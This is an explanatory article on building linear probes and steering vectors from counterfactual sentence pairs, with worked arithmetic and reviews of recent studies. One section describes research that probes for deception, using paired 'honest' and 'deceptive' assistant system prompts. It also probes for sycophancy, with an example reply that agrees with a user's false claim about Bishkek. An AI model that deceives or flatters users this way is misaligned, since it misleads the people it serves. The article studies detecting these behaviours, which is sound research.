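# Linear probes and steering vectors built from counterfactual sentence pairs, and how well they generalise

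## Concepts as directions in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. As it runs, it represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that some attributes of a text, such as its language, its tense or the sex of the person it describes, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. One way to find such a direction is to write two sentences that differ in a single attribute ("He is the monarch", "She is the monarch"), run the model on both, and subtract one vector from the other. The difference can serve as a linear probe, which detects the attribute in other text, or as a steering vector, which a researcher adds to the model's vectors to change its output. Neither is much use unless the direction also works on text other than the sentences used to find it.

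### From text to next-token probabilities

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It gives each token a starting vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model that follows the common LLaMA design, with 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token.

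Each layer has two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step (also called the MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector already there. In the notation of *From Directions to Cones* (2025), if x is the vector for a token at the start of a layer, the layer computes

x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

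x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running vector is the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory, in which different parts of the model store and retrieve information independently. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, so a ten-token sentence produces ten activations at each layer of Gaperon, each made up of 4,096 numbers. The layers only add to the stream, so its final state is the starting vector plus the output of every attention and feed-forward step. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes out this sum in full. A researcher who adds a vector partway through is therefore using the same operation as the layers.

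Attention runs only backwards, so the last token is the only one whose vector can draw on the whole text, and the model makes its prediction from there. The final vector at that position is the context embedding. For every token in the vocabulary the model also has an unembedding vector. To score a candidate token, the model takes the dot product of the two vectors: it multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The score is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities. With λ(x) for the context embedding of the text x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of the token y,

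P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only "king" and "queen", with logits of 2 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. Raising both logits by 5 would change neither probability, because only the gap between them counts. The model draws its next token from this distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes.

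### Reading and writing with one vector

Suppose, for simplicity, that each of a model's activations has only two numbers, and that the activation is (1, 1) for "He is the monarch" and (4, 5) for "She is the monarch". Subtracting the first from the second gives v = (3, 4), a candidate direction for the change from male to female. The length of v is √(9 + 16) = 5.

The dot product of v with the first activation is 3×1 + 4×1 = 7, and with the second it is 3×4 + 4×5 = 32. Dividing these by the length of v, which is 5, gives the projections, 1.4 and 6.4, which measure how far each activation extends along v. The part of an activation at right angles to v affects neither its dot product with v nor its projection. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it compares only their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at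 right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If a pair of sentences about a duke and a duchess gave the difference (4, 3), its cosine similarity with v would be 24/25, or 0.96, so the two pairs would give nearly the same direction. An English sentence and its French translation might give the difference (4, −3), whose cosine similarity with v is 0.

A linear probe scores an activation by its dot product with v and compares the score with a threshold. A natural threshold here is 19.5, halfway between 7 and 32. A new sentence with the activation (3, 4) scores 25, so the probe labels it female. Using v as a steering vector means adding it to an activation. Adding v to the activation for "He is the monarch" gives (4, 5), the activation of the other sentence, and adding half of v gives (2.5, 3), which scores exactly 19.5. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey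 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that adding α times v raises the probe's score by α times the squared length of v. This is arithmetic and holds for any vector, so experiments are needed to show whether the rest of the model then behaves as if the sentence had been about a woman.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) added a male-to-female vector to the context embedding in Meta's open 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For the text "Long live the", the most likely next token was "king" without the vector. It changed to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and "queen" from 0.2 upwards. By 0.4, "king" had dropped out of the top five.

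### Word vectors and the first probes

The idea of concepts as directions is older than large language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it. They found that the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman". They could therefore complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to …" by computing king − man + woman and finding the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the result.

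The early scores overstated how well the method worked. The usual procedure excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, and Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, note that accuracy falls to zero without this rule. They also report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 80.4% on the standard analogy test but 28.5% on BATS, which covers a broader and more balanced range of relations.

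Part of the problem was relying on a single pair of words. Queen is also a band, so the vector for "queen" differs from the vector for "king" in ways that have nothing to do with sex. Drozd and colleagues averaged the offsets of many pairs so that such differences would tend to cancel. With GloVe vectors on BATS, averaging raised accuracy from 59.9% to 68.8% on inflections (student, students) and from 31.5% to 44.8% on encyclopedic relations such as countries and their capitals. On dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, it raised accuracy only from 10.9% to 13.0%. Vectors can still contain information that averaging fails to recover. With Skip-Gram vectors, averaging solved 15.2% of the questions on derived words (bake, baker), while a method that combined similarity with a trained classifier solved 45.6%.

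Probes came from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each hidden layer of an image-recognition network without changing the network. In ResNet-50, which classifies photographs, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. However, a probe can also do well on a layer that has learned nothing. In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

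### The linear representation hypothesis

A word embedding has one vector per word, but a language model's activation for a word changes with the text before it. It was therefore not obvious that the regularities found in word embeddings would also appear in language models. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that they do, in some form. Elhage and colleagues popularised the term in 2022 with the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

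The idea that language models represent concepts as directions has had at least three meanings, which Park and colleagues separate. In the subspace sense, all pairs that differ only in a given concept differ along one common line, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept's value from the model's internal vector. For instance, the log-odds that the next word will be French rise in proportion to a dot product with that vector. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the target concept and leaves other concepts unchanged.

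One of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a probe might detect a trace of a concept that later layers ignore, so the probe would measure the concept but changing the trace wouldn't affect the model's output. Park and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the three claims are connected for the vectors from which the model predicts its next token.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect models to represent concepts as directions. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, analyse a simplified picture of language in which hidden yes-or-no concepts link a text to its next token. They show that next-token training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, tends to make the differences for one concept point in similar directions. Their theorem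 on gradient descent covers only one part of the training problem and holds the context embeddings fixed, so it makes linear concepts in a full-sized model less surprising without guaranteeing any particular one.

Not every concept is represented as a direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle that no single direction can capture. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for features that are not directions. Frequency in the training data also seems to matter. Merullo and colleagues found linear structure for relations whose terms often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive.

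How a concept is defined can affect how well a probe detects it. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello. The probes were 99% accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's, but only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a feature is represented linearly is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. This seems right, and it leaves generalisation an open question in every case, because a direction that works for one combination may fail for another.

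### Held-out tests, out-of-distribution tests and AUROC

A direction will always fit the examples used to compute it to some extent. If fifty vectors of equal length point in random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, each will have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 (1 divided by √50) with their average, because it is included in that average. A fifty-first random vector would typically have a cosine similarity with the average within 0.02 of zero.

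For this reason, researchers use held-out tests, in which they compute the direction from some examples and score it only on the others. Drozd and colleagues held out two word pairs from each set of fifty, and Park and colleagues held out one pair at a time. Trained probes need the same precaution because, as Alain and Bengio warn, they can overfit when a layer outputs too many numbers.

Held-out examples usually follow the same template as the examples used to find the direction. If every pair has the form "He is the …" and "She is the …", a direction that captures only the opening pronoun will pass a held-out test perfectly. An out-of-distribution test uses a different kind of text, such as news reports that name women but contain no pronouns. Park and colleagues ran such a test, though they do not call it that. They computed a French-to-Spanish direction from single words and their translations,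 then applied it to passages of varying length from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The direction separated the two languages, while a male-to-female direction applied to the same passages did not. The French-to-Spanish direction therefore generalised from single words to running text, but the two languages differ in almost every word, and directions for subtler concepts may well generalise less easily.

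Many studies report a probe's success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three sentences about women score 9, 6 and 4, and three about men score 5, 2 and 1. Pairing each sentence about a woman with each one about a man gives nine pairs. The sentence about a woman scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a value well below that means the probe's direction is reversed.

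AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can hide a failure on new text. If a change of style raised all six scores by 20, the AUROC would still be 0.89. But a probe that kept its old threshold of, say, 4.5 would label all six sentences female and be right half the time.

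## What makes two sentences a counterfactual pair

How well a direction generalises to new text depends partly on the texts used to find it. "He is the monarch" and "She is the monarch" differ in little besides the person's sex. Two news reports, one about a king and one about a queen, may also differ in country, date, length and tone, and the difference between their activations would reflect all of these differences. Researchers use counterfactual pairs to exclude such unrelated differences, with varying success.

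### The definition

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let z = (z₁, z₂, …) list the value of every attribute of an input. Two inputs z and z′ are a counterfactual pair for attribute i, from value a to value b, if

zᵢ = a, z′ᵢ = b, and zⱼ = z′ⱼ for every other attribute j.

Let f(z) be the model's activation on the input z. In the strictest sense, an attribute has a single direction v if f(z′) − f(z) = v for every counterfactual pair (z, z′). This is a stricter form of the subspace claim that all pairs for a concept differ along one line. A probe could tell the attribute's two values apart even if this stricter condition did not hold.

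The definition assumes a complete list of attributes, which nobody has for ordinary sentences. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which follows Park and colleagues, describes a concept as a causal variable whose value a researcher can change while holding other factors fixed. In practice, whoever writes the pair decides which factors matter. "He" and "She" also differ in spelling and frequency, but most researchers would ignore both differences.

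The number of words that differ is a poor guide to whether two sentences are a counterfactual pair. An English sentence and its French translation may share no words and still be a counterfactual pair for language, if they have the same meaning and tone. Replacing "monarch" with "tenant" changes only one word, but it also changes the person's occupation, power and probably wealth.

The two texts in a contrast pair need only differ in the target concept. They may also differ in other ways, so the two news reports about a king and a queen would qualify. A still looser method uses two labelled sets of unpaired texts. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) does this to compute a direction for logical validity, subtracting the average activation for invalid arguments from the average for valid ones. It takes each activation at the last token before the model gives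 its verdict, and it sorts the arguments by the model's own verdicts, even where these are wrong.

An argument can be valid and have an absurd conclusion ("All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly"). If most arguments in the valid set have believable conclusions, the direction for validity will also partly represent believability. Pairing each valid argument with an invalid one whose conclusion is equally believable would prevent this.

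### Common formats

The simplest pairs are single words. Park, Choe and Veitch took theirs from a dataset of word analogies and found that differences between counterfactual words, such as "king" and "queen", were more parallel to the concept's direction than differences between random pairs of words. The words have no sentence around them, so there is no need to choose which token to take a vector from. Each word is represented by its unembedding vector, which does not depend on context, length or position. The two words in a pair still differ in spelling, frequency and other meanings. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the method is also limited to concepts that a pair of single tokens can express.

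Template sentences put the changing word in a context. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs for each of eight concepts, including emotion, age, size and colour. A language model supplied varied subjects for a fixed sentence, giving pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The subject, grammar and position stay the same within a pair. Zeng and colleagues take the activation at the last token, which is the word that changes. The difference between the two activations therefore contains both what the model represents about emotion and what it represents about the words "happy" and "sad" themselves.

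One result suggests that the directions captured more than vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues studied models that generate both text and images, and added the vectors from their sentences while the models were generating images. When they steered the middle layers of one model, UniAR, these vectors had on average 84% of the effect of vectors made from image pairs. To make those pairs, they instructed an editing model to make the person in a picture happier or sadder while keeping the pose, framing and background. They inspected every pair and redid the failed edits, which were fewer than 5% of the total.

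In a multiple-choice pair, both prompts contain the same question and only the answer letter differs. The question might be "I believe that Bishkek is in Germany. Where do you think it is? (A) Germany (B) Kyrgyzstan". One prompt ends with A, which agrees with the user's mistake, and the other with B, which corrects it. Panickssery and colleagues built steering vectors from hundreds of such pairs, taking the activation at the answer letter, the one token that differs. If A were the agreeable answer to every question, researchers could not tell whether the resulting direction represented agreeableness or the letter A. They can average out the effect of the letter by making A the agreeable answer half of the time, though the choice of letters can still affect how well the vector steers.

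In instructed pairs, the tokens at the point of measurement are the same in both versions. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use a design from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to find a direction for deception. The system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) is "You are an honest AI assistant." in one version and "You are a deceptive AI assistant." in the other. The user then asks for a fact, and the researchers insert the same unfinished reply, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", in both versions. They do this with 306 facts, cutting the last five words from each so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely.

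Bajwa and Poesio use only the activations for the reply's tokens. They exclude the system prompt because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would make the two versions trivially easy to tell apart. In their printed example, they use 7 of the 56 tokens in each version. Length, topic and token identity are therefore the same at every position they measure, so any difference must come from information that attention has carried forward from the system prompt.

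It is less certain what this information represents. Apollo's researchers interpret the difference as the model's intention to complete the fact deceptively. But the part of the fact the model has read so far is true in both versions, and the model has not yet deceived anyone. The difference might instead reflect that the word "deceptive" appeared earlier, or that the model was assigned a villainous role. An instructed pair comes close to the formal definition, but it varies the instruction, which may not be the same as varying the behaviour.

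Bajwa and Poesio call such pairs context-defined, because the label depends on the text before the tokens they measure. In a content-defined pair, the measured text carries the label. Bajwa and Poesio's pairs for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy, are content-defined. In one pair, a geography professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany and asks where the model believes it is. The sycophantic reply is "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and the candid one gives Kyrgyzstan. The user's message is the same in both cases, and the researchers take activations from the reply. The two replies differ in the country they name, their truth, their agreement with the user and their length (one has 12 tokens and the other 14).

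In the loosest pairs, the two sentences share a type of situation but can be worded differently. Bajwa and Poesio took their pairs for high-stakes requests from a dataset that McKenzie and colleagues had generated with a language model. In one pair, the low-stakes request is for help designing a park that everyone will love, and the high-stakes request is for help assessing the risk of a dam failing. Both come from a group that wants advice on a project, but the topic, vocabulary, tone and length all change, so this is a contrast pair and far from a counterfactual one.

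The stakes also don't change at any single token, so Bajwa and Poesio take activations from all the words of the request but leave out the markers between speakers' turns. These markers were identical in the two classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a training example, so including them diluted the signal.

### Attributes that cannot vary alone

Matching sentences more strictly than by situation is often impossible, because the stakes of a request depend on what it is about. A writer can't turn a question about park benches into a matter of life and death without adding a danger, which changes the vocabulary.

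Truth is harder to isolate with counterfactual pairs. Changing "Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan" to "Bishkek is in Germany" makes the sentence false, but it also changes the country. Averaging over many cities might cancel out the effect of particular countries, but in almost every pair, the two names in the true sentence will occur together far more often in the training data than the two in the false one. A direction computed from these pairs could therefore represent familiarity instead of truth. *Toward a Flexible Framework* also notes that no specific pair of tokens corresponds to truthfulness, so single-word pairs don't solve the problem.

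Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, meaning that every combination of their values gives a well-defined output. Language (English or French) and sex are causally separable because all four combinations exist, for example "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Being entirely in French and being entirely in Russian are not causally separable, because no sentence can be both. A researcher can still make a pair that goes from English to French, but shouldn't expect its direction to be independent of the direction from English to Russian.

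The test applies to concepts as a writer understands them, so it determines only which pairs can be written. A model may still mix two separable concepts in its activations, in which case the direction built from those pairs may capture both.

### Attributes with no natural opposite

The formal definition needs two values, a and b, but some concepts have only one. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a text is about an animal. A text that is not about an animal could be about anything else, so it is unclear which sentence should be paired with "a dog is asleep". Lee and colleagues raise the same problem for the Golden Gate Bridge, a concept for which researchers at Anthropic found a direction in a Claude model without using pairs.

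Other concepts have more values than the two that a pair of texts can pick out. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) distinguishes strict oppositions, such as dead and alive, from graded ones, such as the range from ugly through plain and pleasant to gorgeous. Compass directions need two oppositions, north and south as well as east and west. If the concept is a scale, the difference between the two texts gives the line between two points on it, and other values need not fall on that line. The colour pairs used by Zeng and colleagues contrast blue with red, so the resulting vector may be of no use for green.

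One solution is to stop using pairs. Park, Choe and colleagues extended the earlier theory so that a feature such as "is an animal" has its own vector, with a meaningful length as well as a direction. Using the open models Gemma and LLaMA-3, they estimated such vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

Another solution is to choose something to compare the concept with. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automates this for 15 English nouns. "Bank" has no opposite, so it is contrasted with a related word such as "treasury". OpenAI's GPT-4o writes clues for the two words, as if for a guessing game. For "bank", the prompt is "Guess the word from these clues: money, finance, teller, account". For "treasury", the clues are "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The first two clues suit both words, which keeps the subject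 fixed, and the last two point to only one of them. Wang and colleagues take the activation at the final token of each list, and neither word appears in the text.

Much of the work of building counterfactual pairs is discarding bad ones. One filter removed lists in which a clue gave away the answer, and pairs of lists whose lengths differed by more than two tokens. GPT-4o then checked that the clues fitted their words. A third filter removed lists that a trained probe couldn't distinguish using the model's activations, and a fourth removed near-duplicates. About 130 of the original 500 pairs of lists remained for each pair of words.

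Wang and colleagues tested the vectors on unfinished sentences in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o rated from 0 to 2 how far steering moved each completion towards the target word. The average was 1.28 when the sentence already suggested the target, 0.66 when it suggested the comparison word and 0.18 when it suggested neither. A simpler vector, made by subtracting one word's starting vector from the other's, scored only 0.43 on sentences that suggested the target. When they averaged the vectors from several comparison words, the result also steered sentences about related words they had not used to build it.

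These results support the clue lists, with some reservations. Wang and colleagues chose the layer and strength that suited their own vectors and used the same settings for the simpler ones, which may have put the simpler ones at a disadvantage. GPT-4o wrote the clues and the test sentences and also rated the completions, although its ratings agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 200. Even a good direction from "treasury" to "bank" represents only the difference between two financial institutions, and contrasting "bank" with "shop" would have produced a different direction.

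### What averaging can cancel

As with word vectors, researchers average the differences from many pairs because no single pair is clean. Wang and colleagues note that an early steering method by Turner and colleagues, which used a single pair, was sensitive to incidental features of the prompts. Suppose, as a simplification, that the effects of different attributes on an activation add up. The difference for pair number i is then

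dᵢ = v + s + nᵢ,

where v is the effect of the target concept, s is the effect of anything else that changes in the same way in every pair, and nᵢ is the effect of changes peculiar to that pair. Anything that the two texts have in common, such as the chef in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", has already disappeared in the subtraction.

Averaging over many pairs does not change v or s. If the nᵢ are independent and have mean zero, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so the average over 100 pairs is about a tenth the typical size of a single nᵢ.

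Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first representing sex and the second sentence length. Three pairs give the differences (3, 2), (3, −1) and (3, −1), because the sentence about a woman is longer in one pair and shorter in the other two. Their average is (3, 0), which represents only sex. If the sentence about a woman were always longer by the same amount, every difference would be (3, 2), and so would the average. The direction would then partly measure length, even with a thousand more pairs of the same kind.

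According to Wang and colleagues, the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, grammar, shared vocabulary, answer format and the way the prompt presents the task. Researchers can match the two sides strictly on such an attribute, or vary it so that it no longer accompanies the concept. For example, the agreeable answer can be A in half of the questions and B in the other half.

The average difference between paired texts equals the difference between the two sets' averages, so reassigning the partners at random would leave the direction unchanged. The balance that matters is between the two sets as a whole, and writing the texts in pairs is a convenient way to achieve it.

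Adding unpaired examples can improve the balance. In the sycophancy pairs, the sycophantic reply always agrees with the user and the candid reply always disagrees, so agreement is part of s. The dataset that Bajwa and Poesio use, from Vennemeyer and colleagues, therefore includes cases in which the user was right and the model honestly agreed, which make up 29% of the negative examples. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify them. These cases weaken the link between agreement and sycophancy but don't remove it, because all the positive examples still agree with the user.

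### A label mistaken for reasoning

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a case in which the vector appears to consist entirely of s. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had to decide whether one statement follows from another (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to Alice" conflicts with "Alice is married to Bob". The model answered "entailment" almost every time. In one test, it identified none of the 4,957 contradictions.

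To correct this, they computed a steering vector from two sets of 100 contradictions. The model had labelled one set correctly after seeing worked examples in the prompt, and the other wrongly with the ordinary prompt. Using only contradictions balanced the type of problem, but every correct response ended with the word "contradiction" and every wrong one with "entailment", so success was confounded with the final word. The worked examples may have added a further difference, since they appeared only in the prompts for the correct responses.

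When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector at layer 13 of 16 on contradiction problems only, accuracy on those problems rose to 100%. Accuracy on other problems did not fall, because they did not apply the vector to them.

They then ran a "cross-rule transfer test", applying the vector to problems that the model could already solve. If the vector had improved the model's reasoning, it should have done no harm there. On 500 entailment problems, the model's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of problems it wrongly labelled "contradiction" rose from 2 to 298.

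Other tests also suggest that the vector changed which word the model printed but not its reasoning. When Yuan and Vlachos replaced the vector with a fixed bonus to the logit of the desired label, they got identical accuracy on three other reasoning benchmarks of 100 problems each. Adding the vector only at the final label restored all of the contradiction answers, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning restored none.

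The problem was in the two sets of examples, so changing the label words or the formula for the vector didn't fix it. With "Yes" and "No", or "A" and "B", as labels, the model still identified no contradictions, and Yuan and Vlachos report that the difference vectors still lined up with the labels. Computing the vector from the main direction of variation among the activations reduced accuracy on entailment problems to 44.2%.

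The paper describes the two sets inconsistently, and one passage implies that the successes were mostly entailment problems. Under either description, though, the label would change along with success. The text also states that no strength restored accuracy on the contradictions without ruining it on the entailments, but the table of strengths shows 100% accuracy on the original benchmark at several strengths below the 1.5 used in the main test, so the collapse is well supported only at 1.5. Yuan and Vlachos give no figure for the cosine similarity between the vector and the difference between the two labels' unembedding vectors, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

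The same risk arises whenever a researcher sorts examples by the model's answer and takes the activation just before that answer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* obtains its validity direction this way, so part of that direction may be a preference for one label over another. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures within each class, swapping the labels in the templates, or removing the part of the vector that lies along the labels' unembedding vectors. They report no results for these remedies.

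### A planted topic and its removal

The confound in the entailment study was accidental. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced one deliberately, which let them measure how much harm it did. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that covers subjects such as fishing and dog training. They sorted the benchmark's instructions into five topics according to the model's activations, then built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mixture of topics, and about 90% of the other came from a single topic.

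One study built steering vectors from labelled sets without pairs. For each concept, it took the average activation of the concept's examples and subtracted the average of all the concepts' averages. This gives a reference point even for a concept with no opposite. The vectors were scored from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared, how fluent the text was and whether it answered the instruction. The score was 0.565 when the topics in the labelled set were balanced and 46% lower, at 0.306, when they were skewed.

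This happened because adding the skewed vector mostly meant adding the planted topic. The cosine similarity between the vector and the topic's direction was 0.849. Squaring this gives 0.72, so about 72% of the vector's squared length lay along that direction.

If the direction of the topic is known, the repair is simple. Let u be a vector of length 1 along the topic and δ the contaminated steering vector. Then

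δ − (u·δ)u

has no component along the topic. For example, if δ = (3, 4) and u = (0, 1), the dot product is 4 and the repaired vector is (3, 0). Applied to the skewed set, this correction raised the score to 0.583. It would do harm if the concept itself lay partly along u, because it would remove that part too.

Usually nobody has labelled the topics, so Xenos and colleagues proposed a method that needs only the labels for the concepts. It looks for directions along which the activations for the target concept are widely spread and those for the other concepts are not. For each concept c, they compute a matrix S_c that records how far its activations lie, on average, from the common centre in every direction. For the target concept t, they then compute

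A = S_t − r × (the average of S_c over the other concepts),

where r sets how heavily to penalise spread among the other concepts. They keep the k directions with the largest values in A (its leading eigenvectors) and project the steering vector onto the space that these span, which they call a contrastive subspace.

Suppose an activation varies in only two independent directions, one for the topic and one specific to the target concept. Along the topic direction, the average squared distance from the centre is 9 for the target concept and 8 for the others. Along the concept direction, it is 10 for the target and 1 for the others. With r = 1, the topic direction has a value of 9 − 8 = 1 in A, and the concept direction has 10 − 1 = 9. Keeping only the direction with the larger value would therefore keep the concept and discard the topic.

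On the skewed set, this projection gave a score of 0.543 and reduced the cosine similarity with the topic to 0.071. Without using any topic labels, it recovered most of the score lost to the skew. The test covered only ten concepts, so small differences between the scores mean little, but the fall to 0.306 and the recovery from it are large.

The method also helped when nobody had planted a confound. Across three models and all 50 of the AxBench concepts used for evaluation, adding the projection to an ordinary difference of means raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36. This suggests that ordinary steering data contain a lot of unwanted variation, although Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept. Instructing the model to include the concept still worked better on this benchmark, scoring 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.78 for the full method.

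To remove a confound, the projection needs other concepts that vary along it. If almost every example of the target concept came from one topic, and examples of the other concepts rarely did, that topic would have a large value in A and the method would tend to keep it. It would tend to keep a label that accompanies only the target concept for the same reason. To remove that label, a researcher would need examples in which the concept or the label appears without the other.

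## Turning pairs into a single direction

A researcher must then reduce the many pairs of activations to one vector. The main methods use the difference from a single pair, the mean of many differences, a principal component, or the weights of a classifier. These methods can produce vectors at right angles to one another, even from the same activations.

Let hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ be the activations for the positive and negative members of pair i, taken at the same layer, and let dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻.

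### One difference, or the mean of many

The simplest method is Turner and colleagues' activation addition, which uses a single pair and sets v = d₁. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) describes it as running the pair's two prompts through the model, subtracting one activation from the other, and adding the result at one token position while the model generates text. The method assumes that the two prompts differ only in the concept.

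Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues used with their multiple-choice pairs, takes the mean over n pairs:

v = d̄ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that this is the best single vector for moving negative activations onto their positive partners, if squared distance is the measure of error. The error splits into two parts:

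average of |dᵢ − v|² = average of |dᵢ − d̄|² + |d̄ − v|²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = d̄. The theorem concerns distances between activations, so it doesn't guarantee that the mean has the best effect on the model's output. Squaring also gives unusually large differences a lot of weight.

### Why matched pairs give a more precise mean

Reassigning the partners leaves the mean unchanged because the sum can be rearranged:

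(1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁻

The equality fails if a filter deletes "He is the monarch" but keeps "She is the monarch". When every pair is complete, pairing helps only because both sides contain the same chefs, monarchs and park benches. These subjects then cancel exactly, whereas in two unmatched samples they cancel only roughly.

The gain in precision is easy to work out for any one of the numbers in the activation. Suppose that this number has variance σ² among the positive examples and the same variance among the negative ones, and that its values within a pair have correlation r. The variance of one difference is

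σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r),

so the variance of the mean over n independent pairs is 2σ²(1 − r)/n. With m unmatched examples in each class, r is zero and the variance is 2σ²/m. The two are equal when m = n/(1 − r). If r is 0.9, then 30 pairs are as precise as 300 unmatched examples per class, or 60 texts instead of 600.

A high correlation is plausible when the two sentences share nearly all their words, but much less plausible when one is a question about a park and the other is a question about a dam. The extra precision also does not remove a confound that every pair shares.

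### Principal components

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the line along which they vary most. Representation engineering, a method from Zou and colleagues, uses the first principal component of the differences. There are two versions, which are easily confused. One finds the vector u of length 1 that maximises

Σ (u·dᵢ)²,

and the other first subtracts the mean, so that u maximises

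Σ (u·(dᵢ − d̄))².

*EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, implements a pair-centred method that measures each activation from the midpoint of its pair. If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in a pair, they become dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2. These average to zero, so the method gives the same principal components as PCA on the differences without subtracting their mean. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so *EasySteer* picks the sign that gives the positive examples the higher average projection.

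The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) takes differences between randomly paired activations and subtracts the mean difference. If the order within each pair is also random, that mean is close to zero and subtracting it has little effect. But random pairing reintroduces the differences in subject and wording that counterfactual pairs were meant to remove.

Three made-up pairs show how much the methods can differ. Suppose the first number in each activation represents the concept and the second represents sentence length.

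| Pair | Negative activation | Positive activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (4, 1) | (6, 6) | (2, 5) |

The concept has the same effect in every pair, but the positive sentence in pair 3 is far too long. The mean of the differences is (2, 5/3). For the principal component that keeps the mean, the sums of squares and products of the differences form the matrix

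[12 10]
[10 27]

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 2) gives (32, 64), which is 32 times (1, 2), so (1, 2) is an eigenvector. The other eigenvalue is 7, so (1, 2) is the first component. Subtracting the mean makes the first number in every difference 0. Only the second number then varies, so the first component becomes (0, 1), which represents only sentence length.

The angles below are relative to the concept's true direction, (1, 0). The method in the second row scales each difference to length 1 before averaging, which limits the influence of very large differences.

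| Method | All three pairs | Without pair 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of differences | 40° | 0° |
| Mean of differences scaled to length 1 | 23° | 0° |
| First component, mean kept | 63° | 0° |
| First component, mean subtracted | 90° | 90° |

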